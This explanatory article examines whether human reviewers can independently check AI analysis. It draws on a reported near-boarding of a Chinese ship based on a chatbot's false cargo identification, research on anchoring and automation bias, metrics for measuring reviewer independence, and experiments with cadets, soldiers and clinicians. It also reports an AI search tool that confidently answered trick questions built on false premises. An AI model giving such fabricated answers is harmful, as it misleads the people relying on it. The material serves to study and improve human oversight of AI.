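# Independent human review of AI analysis: anchoring, automation bias and blind parallel assessment

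## What a human check on AI analysis is meant to catch

Independent human review of AI analysis means that a person examines an AI system's judgment before anyone acts on it, under conditions that keep the person's errors independent of the system's. Governments that take strategic advice from AI systems usually promise some version of this, in which the system drafts an assessment, an analyst looks it over, and an official decides. Such review depends on the analyst still being able to form their own view after reading the draft, which psychologists have given reasons to doubt since the 1970s. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, forensic science, aviation and online experiments, and very little from intelligence work, so how far it applies to strategic questions needs separate argument.

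### The report on the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a check that came very late. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces made plans to intercept the ship.

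Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is the fullest retelling of how the report came about. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that the identification had come from a chatbot and was wrong. They then called off the operation, according to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War*.

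CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, as a possibility, but nobody has confirmed this. The ship's name and the exact date of the episode are not public either, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

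For anyone designing a review, what matters most is how the error surfaced, and the accounts differ. Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report leaves it unknown how the error was discovered. All of these accounts draw on the same CNN story, so the more specific versions deserve some caution. If a routine procedure caught the mistake, the safeguard worked, though with little time to spare, but if it was caught only because somebody happened to feel uneasy, there was effectively no safeguard. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that there is no information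 on which checks, if any, came before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

The account rests on four unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board and only two said aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. Hindustan Times covered the story with the qualifier "if true". Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspector general investigations, but their letter relied on the public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released does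 not independently establish the failures. The case therefore illustrates how a review can go wrong, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens. One source told CNN that similar errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Two findings from psychology explain why a person placed between an AI system and a decision may fail to catch its errors.

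Anchoring occurs when a figure or conclusion that a person sees early pulls their later judgment toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

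The wheel carried no information about Africa, so any movement towards its number was a mistake. An AI system's estimate, however, may reflect documents that the analyst has not read, so the analyst may be right to move towards it. Anchoring is a problem for review because justified and unjustified movement look the same to an observer, and often to the analyst as well. Words can also act as anchors. Somebody who has just read "nuclear components" will look at an ambiguous line in a cargo manifest with that phrase in mind.

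Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants with the computer made errors of commission, following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other valid instruments, and errors of omission, missing events it had not flagged. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

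A reviewer can find a commission error by checking what the analysis says. The intelligence report stated the false identification of the cargo, so anyone with the manifest could in principle have tested it. An omission error is harder to catch. If an AI system omits a relevant intercept, a reviewer can confirm every line of its analysis and still miss the intercept.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on both kinds of error. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several of CNN's sources describe younger analysts as more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. They may well be right, but the older research gives little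 reason to think that handing the review to senior staff would solve the problem. The evidence has a limit here, because a pilot in a simulator can check other instruments, which are either right or wrong, while an analyst weighing a foreign government's intentions has no equivalent. The analyst therefore has one fewer way to catch the machine's error, and it is also harder to establish afterwards that an error occurred.

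Keating calls the ship episode a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking the manifest, which is likely but unconfirmed by any source. It fits the commanders less well, because they did not know until the last moment that AI had played any part. They were relying on what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague, in a format they had learned to trust, so telling them to be careful with AI output would have made no difference. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

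The two effects also call for different remedies. Automation bias leads reviewers to skip work, so more time and an explicit duty to consult the sources might help, at least in principle. Time was apparently short in this case. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that the adoption of AI is putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. With anchoring, an analyst may read every document in the file and still end up closer to the AI's answer than the documents justify, because the answer came first. More diligence does not obviously cure that, but changing the order in which the analyst sees the documents and the answer might. Later experiments have tested how seeing an AI's answer affects people's judgment.

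### Three jobs that share one name

After the CNN story, the three senators wrote that tradecraft standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review can guarantee that, and how close it comes depends on the reviewer's job. "Human review" can mean at least three jobs: approving, checking for errors, and giving a second opinion.

**Approving** means deciding whether a product may go out or an operation may go ahead. The approver asks whether the paperwork is complete, whether the action is lawful, and whether the likely gain is worth the risk. An approver can do this well without forming an independent view of the finding. A commander might refuse to board a Chinese ship even if its cargo really were nuclear, because the danger of a clash is too great. The job requires authority, a willingness to say no, and knowledge of where the finding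 came from. In the ship case, that knowledge came almost too late.

Approval is a problem when a government offers it as proof that somebody has verified the content. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. If reviewers approve every recommendation from a system with a 10% error rate, about 10 of every 100 approved recommendations are wrong, the same as without review.

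**Checking for errors** means testing a finished analysis against the evidence. In the ship case, a checker would have found the manifest entry on which the identification depended and asked whether the chatbot had interpreted the item correctly. The checker would also have asked whether the intercepted signals concerned this ship. Even this simple check depends on who gathered the material, and the accounts differ on that. In Ynetnews' version, the chatbot brought the open and classified material together, while in The Indian Express' version, the analyst supplied both. If the chatbot gathered the material, the analyst may never have seen some of the evidence behind the conclusion.

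A checker has to see the AI's analysis to check it, so some anchoring is unavoidable. The checker needs to be independent in other ways, by reading the sources instead of the AI's summary of them and sometimes by consulting sources the AI didn't use. The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, shows why. Keating reports that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause. A checker who compared the recommendation with the system's own data would have found that they agreed. Only a newer source, such as a recent photograph, could have exposed the problem.

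**Giving a second opinion** means answering the same question again. The analyst works out what the ship is carrying from the manifest and the intercepts, rather than evaluating the chatbot's reasoning, and produces an answer that can be compared with the AI's. This job needs the most independence of the three, because the answer is useful only as separate evidence. If the analyst has absorbed the AI's conclusion beforehand, a decision-maker who sees the two assessments agree gains confidence from what is really one assessment counted twice. Checking depends less on independence, because a misread line in the manifest is still an error even if the checker who noticed it was thoroughly anchored on the rest of the report.

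A reviewer is independent in this sense if they are no more likely to make errors on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the others. They don't have to be better than the AI, or even especially good. A mediocre analyst who makes different mistakes from the AI can catch errors that a brilliant analyst with the same blind spots as the AI will miss. A reviewer's independence has to be measured and can't be inferred from their job title or position in the organisation.

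Red teams fall somewhere between checking and second opinions. A red team is a group of analysts assigned to challenge an assessment or to build the strongest alternative to it. (AI companies also use the term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is a different job.) The team would typically list the assumptions the assessment depends on, identify which ones would overturn the conclusion if false, and look for evidence against those. It might then write the best case for a rival explanation, for instance that the suspicious items on the ship were ordinary industrial equipment.

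Red teams are good at exposing weak arguments, but their members are assigned to argue against the assessment, so their disagreement is almost no evidence that it is wrong. Only the quality of their objections matters. A strong case for the alternative is also not an estimate of how likely the alternative is. A decision-maker who wants that estimate has to ask for it separately, from someone who was not told which side to argue.

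### An invented case: undeclared chips at a treaty site

Unlike the question of the ship's cargo, many strategic questions have no answer that somebody could look up. An invented example helps to show what review means for them.

Suppose a treaty obliges its members to declare all the advanced AI chips they operate at certain sites. One member has declared a modest number at a large data centre. Another government suspects there are more, and asks an AI system to assess the evidence: the declaration, satellite photographs of the cooling equipment, customs records, and figures for the site's electricity use. The AI system estimates a 70% chance that the member is running undeclared chips there, while an analyst working alone from the same file would estimate 30%.

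The AI system and the analyst could both have read every document correctly and still be 40 percentage points apart. The AI system may have given great weight to the electricity figures, which are higher than the declared chips would need, while the analyst may think that older cooling equipment explains most of the excess. A checker who goes through the AI's analysis line by line finds accurate electricity figures and sound arithmetic, and reports no errors. The gap remains because it comes from a difference in judgment about what the figures mean, which only a second opinion would reveal.

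The gap has practical consequences. Suppose the government has decided to demand an inspection whenever it thinks a violation is more likely than not, even though doing so does some diplomatic harm. At 70% it demands one, and at 30% it waits and collects more evidence. The approver has to apply that rule and consider whether this is a good time for a dispute, but the probability they start from depends on whose judgment they were given.

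The analyst in this example may be wrong. Even an inspection that found nothing would not prove the AI's estimate was bad, because a site with a well-founded estimate of 70% will still turn out clean three times in ten. There may be no inspection for years, so the government has to judge its review by how it was set up instead of waiting for the outcome.

Now suppose the analyst, who would have estimated 30% alone, reads the AI's assessment first, finds its argument about electricity fairly persuasive, and settles on 55%. That may be a sensible response to a good argument, or it may be anchoring. The minister receives a file containing the AI's 70% and the analyst's 55%, but not the 30%. Since both estimates are above the threshold, the minister reasonably concludes that a human expert has looked at the evidence and broadly agrees.

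## How to measure whether a review was independent

To work out how much of the treaty analyst's 55% came from the AI, an evaluator needs a record of the 30% the analyst would have given alone. If the truth later comes out, the evaluator can also use that record to check whether the analyst followed the AI mainly when it was right, and whether the two make mistakes on the same cases.

### How far the reviewer moved

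Weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the treaty analyst writes down 30%, reads the AI's 70%, and revises to 50%. The analyst has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two original estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Staying at 30% would give 0, and adopting the AI's 70% would give 1.

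The measure comes from research on how people take advice from each other. In the "judge-advisor system", which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, one person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. In 1997, Harvey and Fischer expressed how far the judge moved between the two estimates as a ratio. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied a version of this ratio to 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction in view.

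Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway toward the advice is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate. A weight of 0.5 therefore does not prove anchoring. The ratio measures influence, but judging whether that influence was justified requires other evidence.

The ratio also breaks down when the analyst and the AI start close together. If both start at 70%, the formula divides by zero. If the analyst starts at 68% and ends at 71%, the weight is 1.5, which is large for a change of three points. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one average that leaves out cases with a gap of less than five units and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1, and another that pools all the cases but gives wide gaps more influence. Pooling can change the result. An analyst who moves 20 points out of 40 on one question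 and 2 out of 2 on another has a simple average of 0.75 but a pooled weight of about 0.5.

Cutting the ratios hides people who react against the advice. One alternative divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. An analyst who reacts against the AI's 70% by dropping from 30% to 20% scores about 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards it, while the original formula gives −0.25.

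Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates, across many cases, how much the first estimate and the advice each contribute to the final one. This avoids dividing by a small gap. But Rosbach and colleagues warn that such weights are hard to interpret when both parties had the same information, because their estimates then tend to rise and fall together. This is normally the case when an analyst and an AI system read the same intelligence file.

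Advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident in it. An analyst who writes 65%, sees the AI's 70% and stays at 65% may still present the figure to the minister with more certainty than before. The analyst's confidence is therefore worth recording alongside both estimates.

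Calculating how much the AI changed an analyst's answer requires a first estimate, made before the analyst saw the AI's. A final answer of 55% could come from an analyst who started at 30% or from one who started at 55%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the lack of a first estimate as the main weakness of older reliance measures, which counted every accepted recommendation as reliance even if the person would have given that answer anyway. Asking the analyst for a first estimate afterwards is a poor substitute, because they already know the AI's.

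### Which advice the reviewer followed

Once the correct answers are known, an evaluator can check whether the reviewer switched to the AI's answer when it was right and kept their own when it was wrong. Only cases in which the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's are useful for this. If both said "violation" from the start, the reviewer's final "violation" doesn't show whether they relied on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own.

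Splitting the disagreements by whether the AI was right then gives two rates, how often the reviewer followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Refusing correct advice is also a failure. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links it to "self-anchoring", in which reviewers anchor on their own first answer.

A published automation bias rate can look low because its denominator includes cases where the AI was right or the reviewer was already wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7%, meaning that in 7% of all AI-assisted estimates a correct first answer became wrong after wrong advice. Suppose that in only 10 of 100 cases the reviewer starts out right and the AI is wrong, and the reviewer gives in on 7 of them. The rate over all cases is 7%, but the reviewer gave up a correct answer in 70% of the cases where the AI contradicted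 it with a wrong one.

The two following rates mix two different traits, and signal detection theory separates them. The theory describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, and here the signal is correct advice. One trait is the ability to tell good advice from bad, written d'. The other is the general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality, which is the response bias, written c. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both from the following rates:

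d' = z(rate of following correct advice) − z(rate of following wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(rate of following correct advice) + z(rate of following wrong advice)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer follows wrong advice as often as correct advice. A negative c means the reviewer tends to accept advice, and a positive c means the reviewer tends to reject it. Three invented reviewers illustrate these measures.

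| Reviewer | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Sceptical | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | +0.55 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The sceptical reviewer accepts a third as much wrong advice as the trusting one because they reject more of all advice, including correct advice. A manager might well prefer them for accepting fewer errors, but they are no better at recognising which advice is wrong. An instruction to "be more critical of AI output" could turn a trusting reviewer into a sceptical one without changing d'. To become discerning, a reviewer needs some means of judging the question itself, such as knowledge of data-centre cooling or access to a newer photograph.

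Scepticism can also reduce accuracy. Berger and colleagues show with their model that a readiness to accept the AI's advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the ten datasets they reanalysed, people tended to be reluctant to accept advice, and followed correct advice in only about a third of disagreements.

Guo and colleagues make a similar separation by measuring how much performance is lost to each kind of mistake. They compare how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information and how well that decision-maker could do if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the real reviewer did. The difference is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. Any further loss by the real reviewer comes from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on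 14. A reviewer who accepts 14 of the AI's answers has accepted a sensible number. But if 4 of those 14 are wrong, the reviewer has also rejected 4 correct answers, and so gets 8 of the 20 questions wrong. Telling this reviewer to rely on the AI more or less would not address the problem, which is choosing the wrong answers to accept.

### Which errors the reviewer shares with the AI

To test directly whether the reviewer tends to make errors on the same cases as the AI, an evaluator needs cases with known answers and has to count how often both were wrong.

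Suppose the AI and the reviewer answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI gets 20 wrong and the reviewer 30. If their errors are independent, the reviewer should be wrong on 30% of the 20 questions the AI got wrong, which is 6. Now suppose that 14 of the reviewer's errors fall on those 20 questions.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
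| Only the AI wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 24 | 16 |
| Both wrong (shared error) | 6 | 14 |

The reviewer is 70% accurate in both columns, so an employer who tracks only overall accuracy would see no difference between them. But the reviewer catches 14 of the AI's 20 errors in the first column and only 6 in the second. On the cases the AI gets right, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% in the first column to 80% in the second.

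The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0 in the first column and about 0.44 in the second. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a related measure, Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two parties are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Here kappa is about 0.42. Both measures depend on how accurate the two parties are. In this example, even a reviewer who missed all 20 of the AI's errors would reach a correlation of only 0.76, because the reviewer's other 10 errors would have to occur where the AI was right. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that kappa is undefined if neither party makes any errors. For a government, the share of AI errors that the reviewer misses is easier to interpret and closer to what it wants to know.

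The table also shows why an agreement rate is no evidence of a good review. The AI and the reviewer agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 62 times in the independent column and 78 times in the overlapping one, even though the overlapping review is the worse check. Agreement can also rise because the judges are more accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent judges who are each 95% accurate will agree 90.5% of the time. With this AI, an independent reviewer who was right in about 97 of 100 cases would also reach 78% agreement, but would miss about 3% of the AI's errors instead of the overlapping reviewer's 70%. You cannot tell these two reviewers apart from the agreement rate alone. People tend to treat agreement as corroboration even when the sources overlap, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)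 models as "correlation neglect".

Override rates have the same defect. The AI is wrong in 20 of these 100 cases, so a reviewer who overrides it 20 times may look well calibrated even if they pick the cases at random. On average, 4 of those random overrides would correct an error and 16 would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

However, a high number of shared errors does not prove that the AI influenced the reviewer, because some questions are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicted. People and AI also seem to make errors on the same questions more often than independence would predict. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues,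 2026) compared unaided groups of three online raters with AI models on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The correlation between the groups' errors and the models' errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two different models. A correlation of 0.44 would therefore be unremarkable for people who had never seen the AI's answers.

Even isolated analysts, then, may fail to meet a strict standard of independence. To find out how many shared errors were added by seeing the AI's answers, an evaluator should count shared errors twice, once with the reviewer's first answers and once with the final ones. If the first answers shared 10 of the AI's 20 errors and the final ones share 14, the reviewer abandoned at least 4 correct answers after seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues similarly compared unaided and assisted raters. With one form of assistance, overall accuracy fell by less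 than a point, while accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals use the shared-error count as an audit. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both diagnoses against an agreed reference. In a worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, but in the example they coincide in 1.5%, about twice as many. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such an audit for a hospital's own cases.

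Confirming that a review is independent would take a discouraging number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Gross failures are much easier to detect. In the 100-case example above, independent errors would produce 14 or more shared errors less than once in 10,000 tries. A government could therefore use a modest archive of settled questions to discover that its review is badly compromised, but not to certify that the review is independent.

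### When the truth comes late or never

Until somebody inspects the treaty site, the evaluator does not know the correct answer and so cannot measure shared errors or following rates. The evaluator can still measure how far a reviewer moved from a recorded first answer.

Movement matters most when it changes what the government does. Rosbach and colleagues scored their pathologists' percentages by whether they fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a particular DNA test. The treaty government demands an inspection when the estimate is above 50%. If the AI's estimate is 70%, an analyst who moves from 30% to 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5 but doesn't change the decision, while a move from 45% to 55% reverses it with a weight of only 0.4. Counting how often exposure to the AI moves an estimate across the line doesn't require knowing what is inside the data centre.

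Evaluators can plant errors to test whether reviewers can tell good analysis from bad. They might give some analysts the AI's original assessment and others a copy with misstated electricity figures or a missing customs record. Because the evaluators planted the error, they know which copies contain it, even if they never learn whether there are undeclared chips. They also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every paragraph will catch every planted error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this task, separating how well a person detects errors from how readily they report them.

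Evaluators can combine planted errors with weight of advice by giving some analysts a sound assessment and others a copy whose main argument rests on a false figure. If both groups move halfway towards the assessment they were given, they are apparently following its conclusion regardless of the support for it. This test works best for mistakes of fact. To test reviewers on a disagreement about what accurate figures mean, as in the treaty case, evaluators would have to plant a bad judgment, after first agreeing among themselves that it was bad.

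The remaining option is to assign analysts at random to receive the file with or without the AI's analysis, then compare the two groups. This works even if no exposed analyst recorded a first estimate. If the unexposed analysts average 32%, the exposed ones average 52% and the AI's estimate was 70%, exposure moved the group 20 points out of a possible 38, a weight of about 0.53. Berger and colleagues use a similar calculation for yes-or-no answers. If 80% of unexposed people disagree with the AI and only 40% of exposed people do, about half of those who could have changed their answer did so.

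Comparing people who see an AI's recommendation with people who don't can reveal a bias that overall accuracy misses. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some saw an AI's recommendation, some could explore the evidence with AI tools but received no recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than the control group did, while those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the control group. Knowing more about the task did not protect participants from this shift. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to intelligence analysts, but the method should if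 analysts are assigned to groups at random.

An unexposed group also helps in interpreting before-and-after records, because people sometimes revise an estimate on a second reading without any advice. If analysts who reread the file alone move from 30% to 35%, the evaluator should not attribute a similar 5-point rise among exposed analysts to the AI.

The comparison cannot show which individual was swayed, and it needs a large sample. Berger and colleagues applied their calculation to studies with at least 80 participants each, while a government may have five people cleared to read a given file. With groups that small, one unusual analyst can produce the whole difference, so the evaluator has to pool results over many files. A service could do this by withholding the AI's assessment from one randomly chosen analyst on each file and keeping that analyst's estimate.

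## What happens when analysts see the AI's answer first

Most experiments on this question have used members of the public, doctors or pilots. Two from 2025 used officer cadets and soldiers, which brings them closer to national security work, although one gave participants a quick visual task and the other did not show them a finished assessment.

### Cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation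 was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 participants in an earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In that study, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, and published the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They found that people with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with slightly more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

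On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI knowledge.

Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, but practice scores allow a rough correction. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right and the public got 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as their practice answers, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public did so about 35% of the time.

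A score of 52% on a question with two possible answers is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow almost any adviser. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, rather than more critical of AI. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before and one after ChatGPT's release. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task did not change.

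The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the survey described the source as "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it described the source as still being tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That is reasonable if such descriptions are honest, but here they were unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An agency that labels an AI product "validated" could nearly double the product's influence on reviewers without making it more accurate.

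*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a task much closer to an analyst's work. Twenty-nine soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence studies had half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria. They worked from 50 news articles, which contained conflicting accounts of who was responsible. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions about the articles and summarised them, while the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts, working without AI or a time limit, provided the reference answers and took almost four hours on average.

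The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, mainly on questions with short factual answers. On questions that required an argument, the two groups did not differ significantly, but with only 29 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Two of the questions were trick questions, and the AI search answered both incorrectly. One asked which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "none". Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. This fault is worrying in intelligence work, where a commander's question may well rest on a false assumption.

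The experiment measured the value of having an AI tool. It provides little evidence about anchoring because the soldiers did not record answers before using the tool, so nobody can tell how much it changed their judgments. The score also measured agreement with seven experts, who could have been wrong about a disputed event.

### Pathologists and radiologists

Studies of medical experts provide better evidence of how much an AI's answer influences experts' judgements. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, each expert judged 20 images, and more than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

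The experts gave the AI an average relative weight of 0.51, on the version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts also moved towards the AI when its prediction was further from the truth than their own first estimate, though they moved less in these cases. A ten-second countdown, used for half of the images, raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54.

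The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without the countdown, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But the experts also moved their estimates across 25%, the level needed for the DNA test, to the AI's side 67 times. Only 29 of those switches corrected a mistake, while the other 38 moved an estimate from the correct side to the wrong one. A government that acts when an estimate crosses a threshold could likewise make some worse decisions even though its estimates are better on average.

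Some of the movement probably had nothing to do with the AI. No group repeated the task without it, and on this version of the measure even random variation between two readings would produce a score above 0.

An earlier experiment found that experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

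Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI. The predicted difference between the lowest and highest of their four experience bands was about 0.18 on the same scale, though only two participants were in the lowest band. It is unclear how well this applies to intelligence analysts. Radiologists can often find out later whether a suspicious mass was cancer, which helps them learn when their own judgment is reliable. Analysts who judge a foreign government's intentions may never find out if they were right, so even twenty years of experience might protect them less from relying too much on the AI.

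### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

An analyst can also conclude that the evidence does not support an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects that choice in five online experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the chatbot used in the experiments almost always got wrong.

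In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared unprompted, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2% right. The AI therefore replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

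In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI advice used it more selectively and gave more correct answers than AI users who had no money at stake. But when the advice appeared automatically, they still declined to answer only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for people who had the same incentive but no AI.

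The participants had no reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong about these films, so giving its answer was not foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right. Their experiments show that people stop declining to answer when an AI's answer is available, but they don't show that this is always a mistake.

This could affect how intelligence analysts report uncertainty. Under the NATO guidelines that Nitzl and colleagues used in their experiment, analysts rate how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment given the quality of the information. Suppose an analyst finds the treaty file inconclusive and, working alone, would report that a violation is about as likely as not, with low confidence because nobody has a recent photograph of the cooling equipment. The minister would then know what to obtain next. If the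 analyst first reads the AI's fluent argument that a violation is 70% likely, they might report "likely, with medium confidence" without having learned anything new about the cooling equipment. The minister would then have less reason to ask for the photograph.

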